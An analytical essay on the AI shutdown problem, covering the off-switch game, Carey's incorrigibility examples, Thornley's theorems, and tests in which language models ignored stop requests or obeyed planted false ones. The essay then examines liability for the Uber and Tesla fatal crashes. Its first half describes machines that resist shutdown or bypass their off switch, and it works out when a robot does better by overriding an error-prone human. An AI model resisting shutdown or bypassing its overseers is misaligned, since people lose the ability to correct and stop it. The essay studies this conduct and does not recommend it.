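A hammer can't resist being put down, but a machine that chooses its actions to reach a goal might resist being switched off. The machine has no feelings about being switched off, but it usually can't reach its goal once it is off. If it is good at finding ways to reach that goal, one of them may be to stay on. That would be a problem for the tool argument, which assumes that owners can discard a robot once it stops being useful.

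### "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument at a conference in 2008, using the example of a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains that the robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it will rate any action that leads to being turned off very badly. Unless people design it very carefully, he argues, it will try to stop them from unplugging it. The argument requires only that a machine have a goal and some ability to plan. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls red-faced audience members shouting objections, and others telling him that the argument treats machines as human or applies only to things that evolved. He allows exceptions for odd goals, such as turning oneself off.

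Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point with the phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In a public exchange from 2019, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a simple case. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee, somebody nearby might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of an interruption is *p*, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p* and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot therefore presses the button, and would do so even if pressing it reduced the reward by any amount less than *p*. The robot has not been given a survival instinct, so even a machine that selection had made docile could have this reason to stay on.

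Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that the robot's reason to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that nobody would be stupid enough to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, any more than they would build a car without brakes. The neuroscientist Tony Zador added that attacking people is a risky plan for any robot that isn't all-powerful, because they would fight back. Russell answered that attacking is the best plan in his example because he defined the example that way, and that companies do give powerful systems the wrong objectives, as Facebook did when it maximised clicks, which it later stopped doing.

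LeCun's comparison with brakes is good, but it doesn't count against Russell. Cars stop because engineers fit brakes and test them. Both men think a safe machine needs something like brakes, but they disagree about how hard that is to make.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a machine may have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people ask of it. Fetching the coffee then gives it some reason to stay on, but another reason may outweigh that one. This seems right. Russell's example shows that a machine with a single goal and a suitable button will resist being turned off, but we can learn little from it about how many real machines are like that. Many can't resist at all. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that has no information about people's ability to shut it down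 and no way to prevent them from doing so.

### Three options for the robot

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines whether a machine could have a reason to leave its off switch working. Its model has two players, a robot and a person, and one action the robot might take. The action is worth some amount *U* to the person, who knows what *U* is. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it has only a rough estimate of *U*.

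The robot moves first, and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person. The result is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational person lets the robot go ahead only if *U* is at least 0. On average, then, the options are worth

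act: E[*U*]  
switch off: 0  
wait: E[max(*U*, 0)]

Waiting is never worse on average than the other two options, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0. If *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

For example, a household robot might be deciding whether to throw out a pile of papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 to their owner if they are rubbish and −6 if the owner still needs them. The robot estimates that the two cases are equally likely.

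act: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2  
switch off: 0  
wait: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

So the robot should ask and leave the switch alone. It gains 3 on average by waiting, because half the time the owner prevents a mistake that would mean a loss of 6. The robot leaves the switch working because the owner's decision contains information it lacks, not because a rule requires it to obey.

A random power cut provides no such information. If the power failed half the time regardless of what was in the papers, waiting would be worth 1 instead of 2, which is less than acting at once. So this kind of robot has a reason to protect itself from random power cuts, but not from being switched off by its owner.

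The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.84 and waiting 9.9. The difference is only 0.06, so the robot should go ahead if the time and annoyance of being asked would outweigh that for the owner. People want this in small matters, because a robot that asked about every scrap of paper would be a nuisance. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the similar point that a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

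### When people judge wrongly

The owner may also make mistakes. Suppose the owner judges wrongly with probability *e*, stopping the robot when the papers are rubbish or letting it throw out ones that matter. Waiting is then worth

½(1 − *e*) × 10 + ½*e* × (−6) = 5 − 8*e*

Waiting is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 2, only if the owner's error rate *e* is below 37.5 percent. If the owner is wrong 40 percent of the time, waiting is worth 1.8, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

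The limit depends heavily on the robot's confidence. Let *G* be the expected gain from good outcomes, here ½ × 10 = 5, and *L* the expected loss from bad ones, here ½ × 6 = 3. As long as acting is better than switching off, the robot should wait only if

*e* < *L* / (*G* + *L*)

A very confident robot should tolerate very little human error. For the robot that is 99 percent sure about the papers, *G* is 9.9 and *L* is 0.06, so the limit falls to about 0.6 percent.

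Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. It advises against building such robots with learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

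Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the human error rate at which a machine should stop deferring is low enough to matter in practice. In an example adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and +90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob should stop asking once *e* passes about 1.2 percent. People surely mislead their assistants more often than one time in eighty, because they mumble, are being polite or don't know what they want.

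Neth's other objection is that a robot might not value the answer at all. A theorem shows that free information never makes a decision worse on average, provided the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. Some decision theories instead give extra weight to the worst outcomes and can recommend avoiding evidence that might mislead. Designers might have good reasons to build a robot that is cautious in this way. Real machines can also only approximate perfect belief revision, because it requires too much computation.

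A confident robot may be right to ignore a confused owner, as the car is right to ignore the toddler, but only if its confidence is justified. The off-switch game was attractive because the robot would check with people, so designers wouldn't have to write down exactly what people want. If Neth is right, designers have to get the robot's starting estimates right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth doesn't show that robots would often refuse to wait, but a single refusal could cause serious harm if the action can't be undone.

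### Faulty robots and missing information

People want an off switch mainly in case the machine is faulty, but a fault can remove the machine's reason to let itself be turned off. Suppose a programming error makes the household robot count a loss of 6 as a gain of 6. It now calculates that throwing out the papers is worth either 10 or 6, for an average of 8. Since both values are positive, the owner's opinion can't improve the robot's decision. If the robot allows for any human error, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*), which is less than 8, so it throws out the papers.

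*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a sign error like this one. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, the machine has a 10 percent chance of being faulty, and in half of those cases it does 50 units of damage. The average loss is therefore 2.5 units, more than the machine could ever gain by working well. Adding a shutdown command that the machine can choose whether to obey doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. If engineers instead hard-code the machine to stop on command, its average value rises to 0.9.

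Even this works only if the machine can't avoid the situations in which the command applies. Carey considers rewarding it for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, a machine that is working properly switches itself off to collect it. If the reward exactly matches what the machine would have earned by carrying on, then a trivial benefit from getting around the button, such as reusing the button's parts, is enough to make the machine do so. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small shutdown module that engineers can verify, and that theorems about well-designed robots are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This is the most useful of the objections for a designer, who can learn from it which part has to be right when others are wrong.

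The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example a robot has some code for deleting files on its owner's computer. The robot can see whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind, but only the owner knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

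| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, an owner with version 1.0 expects −1 from the code and stops it, while an owner with version 2.0 expects +2 and lets it run, for an average result of 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and waits with modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. The best plan therefore has the robot run code without asking its owner half the time, even though both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

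In this case, if the robot reports which kind of code it has, the owner can approve exactly the combinations that work, and the average rises to 2 with the robot always waiting. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a robot can always wait for a rational person who knows everything it has observed. In some of their examples, however, the robot waits less often under the best plan when the person gets a little more information or the two can exchange short messages. A brief summary of what a machine is about to do may therefore not be enough.

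### The shutdown problem

In the off-switch game the robot is trying to help. Thornley studies agents with goals of any kind, using a problem that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that

1. shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

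Any two of these are easier than all three. A brick does nothing to protect or press its button, but it isn't much use.

Thornley proves three theorems about why the combination is hard. The first is that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get somebody to press it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about tampering itself.

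The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. For example, an agent that collects facts might have a short run or a long one and find 0 to 5 facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts in runs of the same length, and can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to make its run shorter or longer.

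According to the third theorem, a more patient agent can be more useful, but it will also give up more to control the shutdown button. For example, a useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now. But it should then also be willing to give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101.

Thornley thinks training the agent to dislike tampering can be only part of the solution. Nobody can yet tell whether a trained agent has learned a general aversion or has only learned to avoid the kinds of tampering its trainers thought of. The aversion might also be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent later has much more to gain from tampering.

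Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running when nobody has objected and prefer to stop once somebody has. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and the agent may also care about complying. This is a fair criticism of the first theorem, though the part about evidence repeats the reasoning of the off-switch game, so it fails in the cases that Carey and Neth describe. Thorstad's main target is the claim that machines nobody can stop might destroy humanity, which needs much stronger premises than an ordinary owner's concern does. A delivery robot that ignored one stop command in a hundred would be unfit to sell, even though it would threaten nobody's survival.

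Thornley suggests building agents with gaps in their preferences. Such an agent would prefer more facts to fewer in runs of equal length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, and so no reason to interfere with the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for gaps of this kind. In 2026 Thornley and others trained simple agents to behave this way in a game of collecting coins on a grid, with nearly perfect results by their own measures. Thorstad points out that when pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, an ordinary agent presses it, while Thornley's kind does so only about half the time, however many coins are at stake. He calls this a "safety tax", and doubts that it is justified until there is better evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

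### Building and testing a way to stop

In tests since 2025, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown. The tests don't establish how common the problem will be, but they show that owners can't assume an off switch will work. A hammer needs no special design for its owner to put it down, but the makers of a machine that pursues goals have to design it to allow shutdown and test that it does, as carmakers do with brakes.

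How often a model complies with stop requests in one setting is a poor guide to how often it will in another. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, sent 63,000 stop requests to seven current models partway through recorded software tasks. No model complied every time across all the scenarios. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9 percent of requests in one set of tasks and 11.7 percent in another.

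Some failures come from unclear requests. Thorstad cites researchers at DeepMind who got three leading models to comply fully in one such test by telling them exactly how to shut down. It also matters who is asking. In some runs, Biyani and colleagues gave the models no way to check where a request came from and planted false stop requests in the files the models were reading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests. Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped for only one, but in the same kind of task it also failed to comply with 23 percent of genuine requests. When the researchers added a way to verify the sender's signature, it complied with every genuine request. As with the toddler in the car, an off switch should work only for the right people.

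Carey's argument suggests that at least one way of stopping a machine should not depend on the machine's judgement. In a robot, this could be a relay that cuts power to the motors. For a software agent, the owner could use a system that the agent can't change to cancel its passwords and its access to other services. A person still has to use the switch, and may hesitate if the machine objects.

Designers also have to decide what "off" means. In the basic game, switching off is always worth 0, as though nothing happened. A vacuum cleaner that stops in the middle of a room comes close to that, but a car that cuts its engine in the fast lane may cause the crash its passenger was trying to prevent. A safe stop means slowing down and pulling over, so much of the car has to keep working while it stops. Engineers can't build the whole stop into one small module, so they need to test it on the road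 as well as in the workshop, including with some sensors broken.

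## The Tempe and Key Largo crashes: who answers for an automated car

A person can stop a machine only after noticing that it needs stopping. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon.

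An Arizona court convicted the employee in the Uber car, and prosecutors never charged the company. In Florida, a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. According to the tool argument, the fault for harm lies with a machine's operator or maker, never with the machine. Nobody blamed the machine in either case, but dividing the fault among the people and companies involved was much harder than ruling out the machine.

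### How the Uber car lost track of Elaine Herzberg

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, and its investigators had the car's own records.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. At 9:58 pm on 18 March it was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, on a dry road with street lights. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away.

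| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately staying still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
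| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It relied instead on assumptions about each class of object, for example that a vehicle would drive along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough either, because the software didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

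With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was impossible, and it predicted a collision for the first time. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay for hazards that called for very hard braking, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver a chance to take over, but the software didn't alert the driver that it was waiting. If braking within set limits could still prevent the crash after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

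A rough calculation shows how much the limits on braking mattered. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v*₀ will, after a distance *d*, be travelling at

*v* = √(*v*₀² − 2*ad*)

When the software predicted the collision, the car was moving at 19.3 metres a second (43 mph) and had about 22 metres to go. Uber allowed it to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate it would have hit Herzberg at about 8 metres a second, or 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. Within that limit, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph even if it had started braking at once. (These figures ignore the short delay before brakes take hold.)

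Removing only the one-second wait would have made little difference. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and let the braking build up four times as fast, which lowers the estimated impact speed to about 23 mph. It also made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and the car stopped in time.

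The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking from the factory, but Uber's system disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to give one system priority over the other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, re-created the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

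### The safety driver and Uber's decisions

The employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving. According to the NTSB, a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer away 0.02 seconds before impact.

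Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged unusual events, but the tablet had recorded no activity. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She was not watching the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

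Several of Uber's decisions made her inattention more likely and more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, every test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras faced the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

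Uber also trained its drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and used motorised dummies for practice. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and drivers often encountered such pedestrians. The company therefore knew of a common hazard that its software wasn't designed to anticipate. It had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators has found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. As a test car improves, the person watching it therefore becomes less likely to catch a failure. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross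 there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

### The case against Vasquez

In March 2019 the county attorney Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with the company before. In her letter, Polk (2019) gave no reasons but recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

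Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, NHPR reports.

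Both arguments can be true. Vasquez did something plainly dangerous that Uber had forbidden, and Uber had set up a test in which one person's lapse was enough to kill someone. The criminal court had to decide only whether she was guilty, not how much of the fault was Uber's.

### A driver with his foot on the accelerator

The Florida car's Autopilot could steer within a lane and control speed, but the car was not self-driving because the driver had to watch the road and remain in charge. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the events both sides agreed on.

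On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a dark, two-lane road. Autopilot limits its speed to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and didn't apply its emergency brakes. It drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

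McGee admitted at once that he hadn't been looking. He agreed that if he had been, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also testified that he believed his car would stop for a parked one.

In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did little to restrict it. According to the manual, the steering feature was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but he could still use it on a county road.

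The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it wasn't meant for, let drivers stop paying attention, and braked only for obstacles in the car's lane. They also said Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it, and that no car would have stopped when its driver was "telling it to 'go.'"

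Tesla's best argument is that McGee was pressing the accelerator. He could have dropped his phone and run the stop sign in any car, as the victims' own experts conceded, and other drivers have run the same sign without Autopilot. But the case against Tesla doesn't depend on the car overriding the accelerator. If McGee reached for the phone because he trusted the car to keep him safe, then disabling Autopilot on that road, or locking him out of it after repeated strikeouts, might have kept him looking ahead. This is uncertain, but his beliefs about the car and his record of strikeouts make it plausible.

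### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, Reuters (2025) reported. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee wasn't a defendant, so Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

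More than four-fifths of that sum is punitive damages. Tesla argued in its motion that Florida law allows such damages only for a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, and that state law would in any case cap them at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. The company also called the compensation excessive.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the result a warning that juries may not accept Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026).

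Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, the victims' side told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Florida's attorney general has taken Tesla's side, while a state bill to limit the liability of companies that make systems like Autopilot died in committee in March, according to Electrek. The appeal could still change the size of the award or overturn the finding that Tesla was liable.

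Bryson's premise about fault doesn't cover how to divide it when the operator and the manufacturer both contributed to the same death, as this jury found. In Tempe, the maker was also the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use, and it employed the operator.

### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame:

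1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do.
2. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves its makers, in ways that nobody wrote down.
3. Its makers and operators may then be unable to predict or control what it does.
4. It would be unjust to blame them for it, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

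Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, they passed that risk to the army, and they didn't make this choice. The commander sent the weapon out but couldn't control its decision, so it would be unfair to hold the commander responsible. Sparrow thinks blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. He thinks soldiers may fight justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths they cause, so he concludes armies should not use such weapons.

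Both arguments rest on reasonable conditions for blame. Most people would not blame a driver who hit a cyclist during a first, unforeseeable seizure, because the driver had neither control nor foresight. But it is doubtful that learning removes control and foresight to the same degree.

In Tempe, nobody could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, or exactly when it would do so. But Uber's engineers expected errors of this kind, which is why they made the car wait before braking. Engineers had also chosen to discard an object's history whenever the software reclassified it, and to turn off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Someone who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground can foresee harm without knowing exactly how it will happen, and so could Uber.

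Sparrow's point about passing on the risk doesn't help Uber much either. Uber was testing its own system on a public road, so it could not use a warning to pass responsibility to an independent buyer. Vasquez had received training about the software's limits, but Herzberg had not agreed to accept any risk.

Learning explains even less of the Key Largo crash. Both sides agreed that the car kept steering while McGee pressed the accelerator because Tesla had designed it to do so. They disputed whether that was a good design.

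Neither crash is therefore a convincing example of a responsibility gap. A gap could still arise if a machine did harm that nobody had reason to expect, even though its makers had tested it thoroughly and its owner had used it carefully. Such cases may become more common as machines learn more and take on wider tasks. But people have to rule out ordinary carelessness before they can conclude that there is a gap.

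### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned about a different mistake, blaming someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but an operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Early accounts of both put much of the blame on operators who were struggling with confusing automated systems.

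The Tempe prosecution partly fits this description. Vasquez was the only person the state convicted, although the NTSB found that Uber's safety culture had contributed to her distraction. Uber's design also relied on her at a critical moment, when the software waited a second for her to act without alerting her. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to take over instantly.

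But Vasquez, unlike a pilot trying to make sense of contradictory instruments, could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and she knew that this was her job. Elish's idea is more useful here for asking why only she faced criminal blame than for showing that she deserved none. The facts about attention help explain her conduct, but they also make it harder to excuse Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car.

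In Key Largo the crumple zone gave the company less protection. Tesla put all the blame on McGee, and the jury assigned him most of it but still held Tesla liable for its share. Much of the difference comes from the kind of case. Key Largo was a civil suit, so the victims chose whom to sue, and they had good reason to look beyond the driver to a company that could pay. Tempe was a criminal case, and the Arizona prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber before they charged Vasquez.

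### Three philosophers who doubt the gap

Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that people can control an outcome without controlling every step leading to it. A commander who can cause an attack by sending out a weapon, and prevent it by keeping the weapon at base, has a kind of control over the attack even if the weapon picks its own route and target.

This is a strong reply to Matthias and Sparrow in a case like Tempe. Uber's managers could have prevented the crash by keeping a second employee in the car, using better brakes or testing at lower speeds. Tesla had less control over what happened in Key Largo, because even if it had switched off Autopilot on county roads, McGee could still have sped through the stop sign. Himmelreich's reply also leaves the question of foresight partly open. A manager can prevent any death in a test by cancelling it, so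 being able to prevent a death isn't enough for blame. The manager must also have had some reason to think the test was too dangerous.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard treats responsibility as a group of practices, such as asking others to explain themselves, judging their character and demanding that they make up for harm. One of these can be appropriate when another is not. Tigard thinks some can even apply to machines, for instance when people correct a system so that it does better next time.

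The Tempe crash supports the first part of this view, because investigators could demand an explanation from Uber without deciding whether any engineer deserved punishment. But correcting the machine is a much weaker substitute for holding someone responsible. Uber rewrote its software after the crash, which may well have saved lives, but a repaired program can't apologise to Herzberg's family or compensate them.

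In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs accepts that there might be cases where no one is to blame for a harm, but he finds it hard to identify a moral problem that this would add to the harm itself. People die in storms and rockfalls without anyone being at fault. If automated cars killed far fewer people than human drivers do, it would be odd to reject them because some of the remaining deaths were nobody's fault.

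This seems right about cars that are very safe and that nobody has handled carelessly. It doesn't excuse a company that took careless risks, and calling a crash an unavoidable accident could help such a company avoid scrutiny. Victims could also lose money when nobody is to blame. The Key Largo jury could make Tesla pay Angulo only because it found fault with Tesla's design or warnings. So if Königs is right that blame can sometimes be left out, a society that uses these machines still needs another way to compensate the people they injure, such as compulsory insurance that pays regardless of fault.

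### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to prevent gaps instead of arguing about whether they exist. Campaigners and diplomats had been calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the two philosophers give it two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
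- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that they may be responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person at the controls. An automatic lift with no attendant could meet both if it reliably stops when something blocks the door, and if an engineer understands and answers for it. A machine can also fail them with a person at the controls, as happened in both crashes.

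The Uber car failed the tracking condition. Everyone at Uber presumably wanted it to avoid pedestrians, and the company's drivers knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, but the software didn't reflect that knowledge. Whether the car met the tracing condition is harder to judge. Engineers understood how the braking worked, and the drivers understood the street, but Uber had no dedicated safety manager to consider both and decide whether the test was safe. The car may have formally met the condition, since Vasquez was trained and responsible for it, but that would be a poor reason to call it well controlled.

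Autopilot didn't track Tesla's stated reasons when it worked on a road that the manual ruled out. As for tracing, different people in the Key Largo case had the knowledge and accepted the responsibility. McGee accepted that he was responsible but misunderstood what the car could do. Tesla's engineers knew what it could do, but the company's lawyers maintained that the responsibility was entirely McGee's.

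These conditions are good for finding weaknesses before a machine goes into use, but less useful for dividing blame after a crash, because they don't specify how much of a failure belongs to the engineer, the manager or the driver. They also leave a lot to judgement, including which reasons are relevant and how much a person must understand. A company could meet the tracing condition in name by getting one employee to sign a form, which would create a new moral crumple zone.

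### Blame, liability and the duty to explain

Answering for a crash can mean having done wrong, having to pay, or having to explain what happened, and these can fall to different parties. A company can owe compensation for a defective product even if no one there acted badly, and the law on this is getting clearer for software. An engineer who did nothing wrong may still be the only person who can explain why a car failed to brake.

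These tasks were divided differently after the two crashes. In Tempe, a criminal court dealt with Vasquez's guilt, a private settlement covered compensation, and the NTSB explained the crash. The law bars people suing for damages from using an NTSB report as evidence, which should make it easier for companies to cooperate with investigators. Uber gave the NTSB a full set of data, and the public learned what the car had been doing to within a tenth of a second. Other companies could also use the report to check whether their own software discarded the same information.

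The explanation of the Key Largo crash came mainly through a lawsuit, six years later. Tesla repeatedly denied having important crash data, and the victims' side hired a forensic expert who recovered it, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla says the court rejected the accusation that it hid or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Even if the company made an honest mistake, bereaved families shouldn't need to hire an expert to find out what a car recorded, and many victims of less serious crashes could never afford one.

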